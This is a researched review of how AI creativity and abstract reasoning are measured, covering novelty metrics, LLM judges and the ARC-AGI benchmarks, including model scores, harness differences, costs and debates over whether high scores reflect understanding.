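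Expressions with rarer wording were more likely to count as creative. An increase of one standard deviation in log perplexity roughly doubled the odds. Even so, the writers judged the rarest quarter of expressions not creative about 91% of the time. In one GPT-5 passage, somebody says the morning blessings "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". The phrase is very rare, but it didn't fit the passage. Judging by rarity would also miss some creative expressions. The line "Even when you're here, you're not here", from a human story, consists of very common word sequences, but a writer judged it creative because of how it conveyed the narrator's emotional distance. About a quarter of the creative expressions had below-average perplexity.

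Both errors occur because the program checks only whether a string of words has appeared before, regardless of its meaning. A typing mistake can score as highly as a fresh metaphor, and a new idea in plain words scores low. In text by two open models, OLMo and OLMo-2, rarer wording was less likely to fit the passage, and the effect was stronger in OLMo-2, the newer and larger model. Human text showed no such relation. A developer who trained a model to raise its n-gram novelty could easily end up with more phrases that are new but don't fit the passage.

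The writers are not a perfect standard either, because they agreed far better on what was ordinary than on what was creative. Saakyan and colleagues report a kappa of 0.78 for novelty, but the writers marked only about 7% of expressions as novel, so most of their agreement was about expressions that none of them found novel. Among the rarest expressions, 9% of individual judgements were "creative", while 21% of the expressions were called creative by at least one writer. That second figure would have been 9% if the writers had always agreed, and about 26% if no two of them had ever picked the same expression.

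In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the Creativity Index and other measures on film plots, practical problem-solving and research papers. The index averaged 0.72 for human plots and 0.53 for AI plots, but it barely differed between unconventional solutions to practical problems (0.76) and conventional ones (0.75), even though the unconventional ones contain the newer ideas. The result for plots is less impressive than it looks because the researchers labelled every human plot creative and every AI plot uncreative, so any measure that recognises AI text would do well. In a check on 100 pairs, people found the human plot more creative 88 times, which mostly supports the labels, though 12 exceptions is a fair number. The gap between human and AI plots also fell from 0.19 to 0.09 when the range of sequence lengths changed from 5–7 words to 5–11.

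They also compared versions of the same film plots from Wikipedia and two film-summary sites. The events were the same, so a measure of the plot's originality should have given every version of a plot the same score. Yet a measure of common sentence patterns flagged 85% of the texts from one film-summary site and 5% of those from the other.

Embedding distance did not separate unconventional solutions from conventional ones in a test by Lu and colleagues, even though embeddings represent something closer to meaning. The researchers had a language model extract five core concepts from each text and averaged the cosine distances between them, much as the DAT does with nouns. Both kinds of solution scored 0.402. A dull idea can contain concepts that are far apart, and a clever solution may involve only a coin and a screw, so the distance between concepts need not reflect creativity.

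### Language models as judges

An LLM judge can at least take account of the idea as well as the wording. Its average scores for the three versions of the film plots were 2.85, 2.85 and 2.65 out of 5, so the wording changed the scores only slightly. It also distinguished human plots from AI ones fairly well, giving the human plots an average of 2.69 and the AI plots 2.02. If the scores roughly follow bell curves, a random human plot would outscore a random AI plot about 76% of the time. People preferred the human plot in 88% of pairs.

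Lu and colleagues nevertheless describe the judge as close to random guessing, with an accuracy of 51%. This figure depends on the pass mark. They counted a plot as creative only if the judge gave it at least 4 out of 5 for both logic and originality, and only 3 of the 300 plots qualified, all written by people. The accuracy was low because the judge rarely gave scores that high, which doesn't show that it was unable to tell the plots apart.

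When Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged 20 problem-solving cases three times each, it gave the same verdict all three times in only 40% of them, and more than half of these consistent verdicts were wrong. In about a fifth of cases, it contradicted itself when asked whether a solution was "unconventional" instead of "conventional". Twenty cases is a small sample and the model is old, but a rating that depends on such a small change in wording is of little use.

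Bhat and colleagues gave three LLM judges the same pairs that the marketing professionals had seen. They showed each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if the verdict changed. They compared the LLM and human rankings for each combination of three judges, three sets of instructions and three kinds of prompt, and the 27 correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.63. The judges often ranked o3 near the top, while the professionals ranked it near the middle.

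Part of this poor agreement may come from chance variation in the human rankings. If the votes were spread evenly, each model took part in about 460 comparisons for each kind of prompt, which gives its win rate a margin of error of nearly 5 percentage points. Most of the win rates lay between 45% and 55%, so another set of professionals might have produced a rather different order, and even a perfect judge couldn't have reached a correlation of 1. But chance doesn't explain why the result depended so much on the choice of judge. On the short observations, GPT-4o reached a correlation of 0.52 and Gemini 2.0 Flash only 0.14 with the same instructions.

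Hou and colleagues report results more favourable to LLM judges. They leave out one human rater at a time and check whether the LLM judge or the omitted rater agrees more closely with the remaining raters. A judge passes if it outperforms more than half of the raters, with a small allowance in its favour. Every judge in their final benchmark passed, including one for the five Torrance writing questions, where the raters were experts. For the other tasks, the raters were computer scientists, and the researchers dropped measures for which they found no suitable judge. Their results show that an LLM can replace a human rater on some well-defined questions, but not that it can judge creativity in general.

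### Calibrating and training a judge

Differences in severity are easier to correct. To do so, Beaty and colleagues had two of their three LLM judges rate each answer. In their model, the probability that judge $r$ gives answer $p$ a score above $k$ is

$$P(\text{score} > k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_r(\theta_p - \beta_{r,k})}}$$

where $\theta_p$ is the quality of the answer, $\beta_{r,k}$ is the judge's threshold for going above $k$, and $\alpha_r$ is how sharply the judge separates good answers from bad ones. This is the same curve as in the Bradley-Terry model, with an answer competing against a threshold instead of another answer. The typical threshold was −0.90 for GPT-4.1 mini, the most lenient judge, and 0.04 for Gemini 3 Flash. With $\alpha_r = 1$, an average answer ($\theta_p = 0$) would clear the first threshold 71% of the time and the second 49% of the time.

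The correction makes scores from different judges comparable, but it hardly changes the ranking of models, which correlated at 0.95 with the ranking from a single uncorrected judge. The correction also can't remove a taste that all three judges share. Agreement between the judges varied by task, from a correlation of 0.88 on a creative writing benchmark to 0.30 on "shower thoughts", witty one-line observations about everyday life. Humour seems to be as hard for models to score as it is for people.

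Beaty and colleagues then trained a smaller open model, *AGC-Judge*, on 48,299 of the corrected ratings. On three benchmarks not used in training, its scores correlated at 0.83 with those of the LLM judges. Its correlation with human ratings was lower, at 0.65 on a set of 718 short stories, almost the same as the 0.66 of an earlier GPT-based judge. AGC-Judge can therefore replace a panel of LLM judges at lower cost, but it is only a moderately good substitute for human raters.

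Both judges showed a bias towards AI text on the same stories. Human raters gave the stories by people and those by GPT-4 almost identical averages, 2.93 and 2.94 out of 5. AGC-Judge scored GPT-4's stories 0.51 points higher than the human ones, and the earlier judge scored them 0.83 points higher. AGC-Judge's gap remained even though its prompt identified each story's author as human or AI and warned against favouring AI text.

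Polished style is the most obvious possible explanation, and Beaty and colleagues tested it on 50 answers from a different set of creativity tasks. They had a language model rewrite the human answers in a polished style and the AI answers in a casual one, while keeping the ideas. The average scores changed by about half a point or less on a scale from 10 to 50, whereas AGC-Judge, without the warning, had rated AI answers on the same tasks 11.4 points above human ones. If the gap is only bias, it seems to come more from the kinds of ideas that models produce than from their phrasing, although 50 rewritten answers are too few to be sure.

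## How do the ARC tests measure abstract reasoning, and how have models scored?

The best-known tests of abstract reasoning in AI are the three versions of ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1, 2 and 3. A program can check every answer, so the tests don't need judges. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which Chollet and his colleagues define as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Chollet designed the first version, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he later founded with Mike Knoop, produced the other two.

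### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that skill at a known task shows little about intelligence, because developers can build knowledge of the task into a system or give it enormous amounts of practice. With enough of either, a system can become very good at any number of tasks and still fail at a new one. A chess program, for example, can beat every human player and be unable to learn draughts.

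Chollet's full definition of intelligence is how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills across a range of tasks, taking into account how hard it is to generalise to those tasks. Suppose two people with the same knowledge watch the same three rounds of an unfamiliar card game. On this definition, whoever then plays better is more intelligent, even if both would play equally well after a thousand rounds.

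A test based on this definition has to use new tasks, give few examples and assume only knowledge that all test-takers share. Chollet's puzzles contain no words, and he limits the assumed knowledge to what psychologists call *core knowledge*, such as simple counting, basic geometry, and the ideas that objects persist and that some things pursue goals.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it. ARC needs only this weaker claim to be useful as a test of abstract reasoning, because finding a rule from a few examples is a form of efficient learning.

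### A grid puzzle, step by step

ARC-AGI-1 contains 1,000 puzzles on grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026), in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey of 82 approaches to the tests, reproduce one in which cyan diamonds have to be drawn around red lines. A simplified demonstration might look like this, with R for red, C for cyan and a dot for an empty cell:

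```
Input          Output
. . . . .      . . C . .
. . . . .      . C C C .
R R R R R      R R R R R
. . . . .      . C C C .
. . . . .      . . C . .
```

The solver first has to see the five red cells as one object, a line. The solver then compares the two grids and finds that the line stays in place and eight cyan cells appear around it. The cyan cells form matching rows above and below the line, and each row is two cells shorter than the one before it as they move away from the line.

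This demonstration also fits a different rule, "draw three cells and then one on each side". A second demonstration can rule that out. If a line of seven red cells gets rows of five, three and one, the size of the diamond must depend on the length of the line.

Suppose the test grid contains a vertical line of nine cells. The solver has to rotate the rule 90 degrees and draw columns of seven, five, three and one on each side of the line, 32 cyan cells in all. If any of them is wrong, the score for the puzzle is zero. Solvers get two attempts, partly because some puzzles are ambiguous by design.

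ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps this format but combines more rules in each puzzle. The diamond puzzle would become more like an ARC-AGI-2 task if a dot beside each line set the colour of its diamond and the solver had to work out which diamond lies on top where two overlap. People take about 30 seconds to solve an average ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds to solve an average ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

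### Games without instructions

The foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 and described it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It consists of 135 small turn-based games, called environments. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no explanation of what the keys do or how to win. Each game has several levels. The first is easy, and the later ones combine what the player learned earlier.

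In the diamond puzzle, the designers supply the demonstrations. In ARC-AGI-3 the player has to produce the evidence by trying things out, so the number of actions measures how much experience the player needed. Thinking doesn't count as an action. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the model completes it in $a$, its score for that level is

$$S = \left(\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)\right)^2$$

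If the human baseline is 10 actions, a model that needs 20 gets (10/20)², or 25%, and one that needs 100 would get 1%. The squaring penalises systems that try everything until something works, and the limit of 1.15 stops one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. To save money, the foundation now stops a model in official runs once it has used five times the human baseline on a level, so the 100-action case can no longer occur and any completed level earns at least 4%.

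Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. A model that completes the first three levels using twice as many actions as the human baseline therefore scores 6/15 × 25%, or 10%. If it had matched the baseline on those levels, it would have scored 40%.

A total of about 30% could mean that a model completes every level but takes 1.8 times as many actions as people, or that it plays 30% of the games as efficiently as people and fails at the rest. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the best models are closer to the second case. Once they have figured out how a game works, they generally play about as efficiently as people do.

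### What "humans solve 100%" means

The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 games. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, this means that at least two of the roughly ten members of the public who tried each game completed all its levels on their first attempt. The foundation tested people on 414 candidate games and used only those that met this standard, so the selection guarantees the 100% figure, which doesn't mean that a typical person can solve every game.

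In the published results for the 25 public games, ordinary players completed the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried the game r11l completed it, but only two of 14 completed bp35. The private games are harder for both people and models.

OpenAI made a similar estimate using the ARC-AGI-3 scoring formula in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), putting the average human tester at 48% on the public games. Alberto writes in the newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that humans reliably score above 90%, which is hard to reconcile with either figure.

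The forum user momom2 argues in *momom2's Shortform* that the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI is "basically p-hacking", meaning that the foundation chose its measures to produce the contrast. The criticism is partly fair, because the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among people who completed it, which excludes people who got stuck. But two successful players are enough to show that a game needs no special training, and a model that scored 0.5% was also far below the average tester. The choice of baseline matters much more now that models score above 48%.

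The same problem affects the older versions. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on that year's competition, says that at least two non-expert testers solved each ARC-AGI-2 task. Vahdati and colleagues note that the average test-taker scored only 60%, yet their comparison table gives human performance as 100% on all three versions. An average online worker solved 77% of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1.

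Even the 60% figure is uncertain. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out that the foundation's website doesn't make clear which tasks the figure refers to, and argues for a baseline of around 50%.

### Scores up to September 2026

When ARC-AGI-2 appeared, the best models were already doing well on ARC-AGI-1, which AI systems had struggled with for about five years. Their scores on the new version were close to zero. In May 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0%, according to the forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. The table shows how scores rose afterwards, with the cost per task where the sources give one.

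| Model | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 3.0% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| GPT-5.2 (X-High) | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.8% | – |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | $13.62 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | – |

Models had passed the average test-taker's 60% by February 2026. The Opus 5 score is from July 2026 and appears in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Astra's 95.0% is from September and deserves a little more caution because it comes from OpenAI's own results table in *GPT-6 Astra*. At this level the test is close to saturation and can hardly separate the best models.

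Smaller systems scored much lower. In the foundation's 2025 competition, which strictly limits computing power, the winning team scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 with a four-billion-parameter model, at about $0.20 per task.

On ARC-AGI-3, models started close to zero again. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score at the March 2026 launch, 0.37%. The baseline was then the second-best human player on each game. In April the foundation changed the baseline to the median player on each level and raised the cap on a level's score. Claude Opus 4.6 is first in the revised launch table, with 0.50%.

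Later models improved quickly. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%, Claude Opus 5 30.2% in July and GPT-6 Astra 62.7% in September. Scores from before Opus 4.8 are not strictly comparable with these. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation changed its prompt when it tested Opus 4.8, explicitly inviting models to carry notes forward from one move to the next, and did not retest the six earlier models because of the cost. The new prompt is unlikely to explain the rise from 1.5% to 62.7%, since the foundation intended to keep using it from then on.

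### One model, two harnesses

On the day OpenAI launched Astra, the foundation published two scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference comes from the *harness*, the software that controls what information a model receives and retains during the test.

OpenAI had raised the issue in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The model reasons privately before each move, and the official harness deleted that reasoning afterwards. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. Once the record of a game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest parts.

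The company reran the test with two settings it uses in its own products. *Retained reasoning* keeps the private reasoning from one move to the next. *Compaction* replaces older parts of a long record with a summary instead of deleting them. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

| Model | Games | Official harness | With retained reasoning and compaction |
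| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | semi-private | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | semi-private | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The foundation tests commercial models on a set of 55 semi-private games, which are harder than the public ones. This difference makes some published comparisons misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with Sol's 7.8% and Opus 5's 30.2% without mentioning that the games differ. The two settings roughly tripled Sol's score on the same games, but the result doesn't show that Sol is better than Opus 5.

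The foundation uses a plain harness for fairness, so that every model gets the same interface, and because people who know a benchmark can build their own intelligence into a harness. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a version of one public game, but on another game it scored 0.0% with and without the harness. The foundation takes this as evidence that such strategies don't transfer to new games. However, neither game is among the three that it says outside researchers were hired to target, so the example may show that transfer is uneven rather than absent.

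OpenAI replies that no test measures a model in isolation. Its models learn to work with their earlier reasoning available, and customers normally use them that way. In OpenAI's view, the official harness tested a model without access to that reasoning.

Chollet largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge about it, but had no objection to general settings that any customer can use. He saw "a potential parity issue" if each company's model ran with different settings, but considered this acceptable as long as everyone reports the settings and the cost. The foundation now publishes results from both its standard harness, in which a model carries forward only the notes it saves, and the *Provider Adapter*, which also retains reasoning and uses compaction.

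Astra's 99.9% is the better figure for comparison with humans because it comes from conditions closer to those of the human testers, who remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier. It can't be compared with another model's score in the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage put Astra's 99.9% next to Sol's 7.8%. Other models might also gain a lot from better memory. TNW reports that a harness built by Nvidia took Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level, although a custom-built harness may provide more help than memory alone.

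With the Provider Adapter, Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected people to stay more efficient than AI even after models began to complete the games. The foundation calls the result a major milestone but says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and clear goals, which much of the real world lacks.

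### Cost per task

The foundation also publishes the cost of each run, because a system that needs huge amounts of computation to solve puzzles is not efficient in every sense. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* estimated that paying a person to solve an ARC-AGI-1 task cost about $5. Vahdati and colleagues report that an early version of o3 cost $27 per task in its cheaper mode and about $4,500 in its most expensive one. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 solved 93.0% of the tasks at $1.88 each. Vahdati and colleagues attribute much of the fall in cost across models to running fewer attempts in parallel, so better reasoning doesn't explain all of it.

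Human testers on ARC-AGI-2 received at least $115 for attending, plus $5 per task. GPT-5.2 cost $1.90 per task, less than the $5 payment alone.

People are still much cheaper on ARC-AGI-3. Astra's run in the standard harness cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 per game. The 99.9% run cost less, about $342 per game, because the model repeated less of its reasoning. A human tester cost $12.78 per attempted game plus $5 for each one completed. If people complete 42% of their attempts, as on the public games, they cost about $35 per completed game, roughly a tenth of the per-game cost of the 99.9% run.

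Such comparisons depend on what is counted. A tester's fee mostly pays for time and willingness to take part. The foundation calculates that the energy a person's brain uses during a game would cost less than a tenth of a cent if bought as electricity. Chollet's definition is mainly about experience, and the number of actions measures experience better than price does. Astra needs few actions to learn a game but does a great deal of computation between them.

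### Practice on similar puzzles

A test of efficient learning also has to control for what a model practised before the test, but nobody outside the AI companies can check this properly. According to the launch paper for *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation gave Gemini 3 Deep Think puzzles from the older ARC-AGI-2 as grids of digits, without mentioning ARC or any colours. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC uses for those digits, so its training data probably included a lot of material from the benchmark.

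Memorising the public puzzles would not be enough to solve the private ones, but a developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of such puzzles, the private ones may contain little that is new to the model. The foundation believes this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and 2, intentionally or not, so it deliberately made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones.

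That makes targeted practice harder but doesn't rule it out. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and The Decoder compares the model's ARC-AGI-3 result with its score on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, about the same as two other leading models, and led Opus 4.8 by far less than on ARC-AGI-3. It did very well on a game with common mechanics, stating the hidden rules before its first move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same type, though the Witness results don't establish what Anthropic trained the model on, and two games are not much evidence.

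## Do high scores show that models grasp the abstraction?

ARC's scoring program checks only the finished grid, so a score can't show whether a model found the rule the designers intended. To test this, researchers have asked models to state their rules, rewritten puzzles in unfamiliar symbols, and set several tasks that depend on the same rule.

### Stated rules on ConceptARC

Beger and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for the rule behind each puzzle as well as the answer. They used all 480 ConceptARC puzzles, 30 for each of 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Each model had one attempt at every puzzle as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour, and one attempt at it as an image. The human answers came from an earlier study, whose participants saw only images and drew the output in an editing tool.

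The researchers sorted the rules by hand into three categories. A rule was *intended* if it captured the abstraction the designers wanted, *unintended* if it fitted the demonstrations but relied on something else, and *incorrect* if it didn't fit the demonstrations. These categories involve judgement, but different people applied them similarly. When four people independently sorted 192 of the rules, pairs of them agreed 85% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.70.

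Claude's rule for the middle-colour puzzle was unintended. It found the colour codes that occurred least often and returned the second smallest. The answer was right only because the middle colour happened to have that code. On a strip of red, blue and green, which ARC codes as 2, 1 and 3, the same rule would return red instead of blue.

In another puzzle, the solver had to find the shape at the bottom of a stack. Claude chose the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box, the smallest rectangle that contains it. A partly covered shape often fills less of that rectangle, but so would a thin diagonal line on top of the stack.

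The table shows results at medium reasoning effort with Python available. For the text rows, the last column is calculated from the published percentages.

| Solver | Input | Right grid | Share of right grids with an unintended or incorrect rule | Intended rule, whether or not the grid was right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | text | 75.6% | 27% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | text | 60.4% | 28% | 46% |
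| Claude Sonnet 4 | text | 55.0% | 19% | 57% |
| o3 | images | 29.2% | 30% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | images | 6.9% | 39% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | images | 5.8% | 21% | 24% |
| People | images | 73% | 7% | at least 54% |

With text input, o3 produced slightly more correct grids than people did, but it relied on an unintended or incorrect rule much more often. That gap could be anywhere from about 1 to 20 percentage points, because the researchers couldn't classify 19% of the rules people gave for correct grids. The low end is unlikely, since all of those rules would have to be unintended or incorrect, which would bring the human figure to 26%.

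When the puzzles were presented as text, o3 produced correct grids about 20 percentage points more often than Claude, but the two models stated the intended rule equally often. Much of o3's lead came from puzzles where it found a different pattern that worked. The stated rules therefore don't support using grid scores to rank o3 well above Claude in humanlike abstraction.

The rules people gave for the puzzles more often contained words like "object", "shape" or "line", while the models' rules more often mentioned cells, rows and values. Beger and colleagues consider this analysis preliminary, partly because they themselves chose which words to compare.

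With images, by contrast, scores understate how often models find the intended rule. All three models stated that rule more often than they produced the right grid, Gemini four times as often. They often misjudged the size of the grid or put an object slightly in the wrong place. The researchers found such visual errors in about half of o3's answers and three quarters of Gemini's. The required answer format can also hide ability. When Claude worked from text without Python, its score rose from 60% to 73% once the researchers accepted correct grids with stray brackets or commas.

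### Shuffled alphabets

The debate over letter puzzles is older. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* that GPT-3 solved letter-string analogies about as accurately as people. Lewis and Mitchell challenged this result with their shuffled alphabets. The solver sees the new order, as in this mild example, in which only "d" and "m" have swapped places:

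```
a b c m e f g h i j k l d n o p q r s t u v w x y z

f g h  →  f g i
j k l  →  ?
```

In this alphabet "i" follows "h", so the rule is to replace the last letter with the next one. The letter after "l" is "d", so the answer is "j k d". A solver who uses the ordinary alphabet writes "j k m", and one who has learned only "change the last letter to i" writes "j k i". Unlike most ARC errors, each of these errors points to a specific wrong rule.

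According to *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026), 136 people averaged 75% on Lewis and Mitchell's problems, compared with 49% for GPT-3, 35% for GPT-3.5 and 45% for GPT-4. GPT-4 scored no higher than GPT-3 on these problems, although it was far better at most other things. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a review, describes a similar result with number puzzles in a three-by-three table. When the blank moved from the bottom right corner to another position, people did about as well as before, but the models struggled.

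Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that finding the next letter in a reordered alphabet requires exact counting, which language models of the time did badly for reasons unrelated to analogy. They let GPT-4 write and run code to do the counting, and reported that it then did about as well as people. If they are right, GPT-4 had found the rule but failed to apply it, much like the models that saw ConceptARC as images. But people solved the puzzles without running code, so GPT-4 still lacked something that the puzzles require.

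These models are now several generations old. More recently, *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested two small open models, one each from Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families, on letter strings in the ordinary alphabet. After two worked examples, both largely solved puzzles that required the next letter. Puzzles that required the previous letter were harder. On these, the Gemma model got the changed letter right only 24% of the time, though it always copied the unchanged last letter correctly. Even small models can now solve the easier kind of puzzle that started the debate, but these results don't show how they would do with a shuffled alphabet.

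In a related experiment, De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (*Semantic Deception*, 2025) gave models a table that assigned a word or punctuation mark to each digit and operator, followed by a sum in the new notation. With one table, "34825 + 6071 =" becomes "what is the capital of France , answer in one word". The correct response is 40,896, either in digits or in the new notation.

GPT-4o and DeepSeek v3 always recognised that they had to do a sum. The reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek r1, sometimes answered the question about France or got confused. So a model with more thinking time can be worse at ignoring a familiar meaning, at least in this early generation of reasoning models. When meaningless strings of letters replaced the words, the models almost always attempted the sum, so unfamiliar symbols alone don't explain the distraction.

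### One rule, five uses

Someone who understands a rule can usually do more with it than answer one question. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, turned this idea into a test. They took the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and gave each model five further tasks for each puzzle. For the middle-colour puzzle, the tasks might look like this:

- *Definition*: write a program that returns the middle cell of any strip.
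- *Classification*: look at five strips with answers and decide which follow the rule. All five decisions must be right.
- *Constrained generation*: make up a new strip and its answer.
- *Editing*: repair a strip whose answer is wrong.
- *Inversion*: given a single green cell, make a strip that would produce it.

Programs generate the examples and check the answers, so no one has to grade a rule. The researchers also wrote 50 new puzzles, called P-ARC, that no model could have seen in training. The table gives the share of puzzles where a model produced the right grid and the share where it passed all five further tasks.

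| Model | ARC-AGI-1: right grid | ARC-AGI-1: all five tasks | P-ARC: right grid | P-ARC: all five tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 58% | 45% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88% | 38% | 64% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 47% | 31% | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 73% | 21% | 24% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63% | 39% | 17% | 2% |

The large drops are weaker evidence that models fail to grasp the abstraction than they seem. A model that passes each of five unrelated tasks 85% of the time will pass all five only 44% of the time (0.85⁵). GPT-5.4 scored between 74% and 85% on the individual tasks, close to its 84% for the grid, so most of its drop comes from having to pass all five.

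Beger and colleagues measured how much task variety adds by retesting GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles for which it had already passed every task. Giving it five different tasks once each exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% when it was given one task five times. Variety therefore reveals some failures that repetition misses, but the difference is only about five percentage points (confidence interval 1 to 10.5).

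The ranking of the models is better evidence that a grid score is an incomplete measure. Kimi K2.5 produced the fewest correct grids, 24 points behind Claude Opus 4.6, but it passed all five tasks about as often as Claude. Gemini and Claude were nearly equal on grids but 20 points apart on the five tasks.

The researchers also conclude that models "frequently contradict" a rule they have correctly stated as a program. When the program was correct and the answer to another task was wrong, the two agreed only 21% of the time on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. But a correct program and a wrong answer must nearly always disagree, so the low figure mainly shows that the wrong answers didn't come from one consistent misreading of the puzzle.

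A model's error rate after it has written a correct program is more informative. Based on the published counts, GPT-5.4 in these cases misclassified about 3% of the examples it was given, and about 18% of the new examples it made up were invalid. The model therefore sometimes fails to use a rule it can state, though it usually succeeds. It started each task in a new conversation, so it couldn't look back at its program.

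The P-ARC results are harder to interpret. Every model did much worse on the new puzzles. Practice may have helped on the public ones, but the researchers estimate that P-ARC is also harder than ARC-AGI-1. The models also ran at low reasoning effort. The researchers kept a new puzzle if at least one of a few colleagues solved it, but nobody measured how often people pass all five tasks, so it would be wrong to compare the models' 1–8% with an assumed human score of 100%.

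One result from P-ARC does suggest shallow understanding. When the models had to spot wrong answers, they most often missed the ones made by people. GPT-5.4 accepted 47% of these, but almost none of the wrong answers produced by programs. Someone who slightly misunderstands a puzzle makes a plausible error, and noticing it requires an exact grasp of the rule. A program's error, such as a randomly recoloured patch, is much easier to spot.

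### Training on a test's format

A model trained on many puzzles of one kind may learn habits that work only for that kind. A simple check is to change the symbols and keep the puzzles otherwise identical. In a preliminary experiment, Beger and colleagues replaced ARC's digits with signs such as "!" and "?" and tested GPT-5.2, a newer model than those in their main study. The model's average score over two runs fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2.

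The digits are only labels for colours, so changing them should hardly affect a solver who understood the puzzles purely in terms of shapes and positions. Beger and colleagues conclude that the model has adapted too closely to the usual notation. Some of the drop could have another cause, such as how the model splits punctuation into tokens. GPT-5.2 still solved 65% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in a notation it had probably never been trained on, so training on the usual notation explains only part of its score.

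The Duke University harness took Claude Opus 4.6 to 97.1% on one public game but left it at 0% on another. These scores are weak evidence about training, since a harness contains strategies that people wrote and leaves the model itself unchanged. The Decoder describes the first game as known and the second as unfamiliar, but according to the launch paper for *ARC-AGI-3*, the researchers had access to neither when they built their harnesses. The 97.1% score does show that Opus 4.6 could read the screen and press the right keys, so its problem on the first game was the lack of a strategy. Chollet objects to such help because ordinary people manage without it, and he thinks a general intelligence should too.

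Witness comes closer to testing the effect of training on lookalike puzzles. Claude Opus 5 gained far less over Opus 4.8 on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 completed five public ARC-AGI-3 games that no model had completed before. On Witness, Opus 5 only tied with Claude Fable 5, although Anthropic's Fable-class models had reached only about 20% on ARC-AGI-3.

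The Decoder reports that Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, pointed to several weaknesses in the case against Opus 5. He said its loss to Opus 4.8 on the game with an unusual combination of rules could be an isolated setback, because the older model also beat it on some ARC-AGI-3 games. He added that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole. Ning later clarified that the gains on Witness were broader than one type of game, though much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3.

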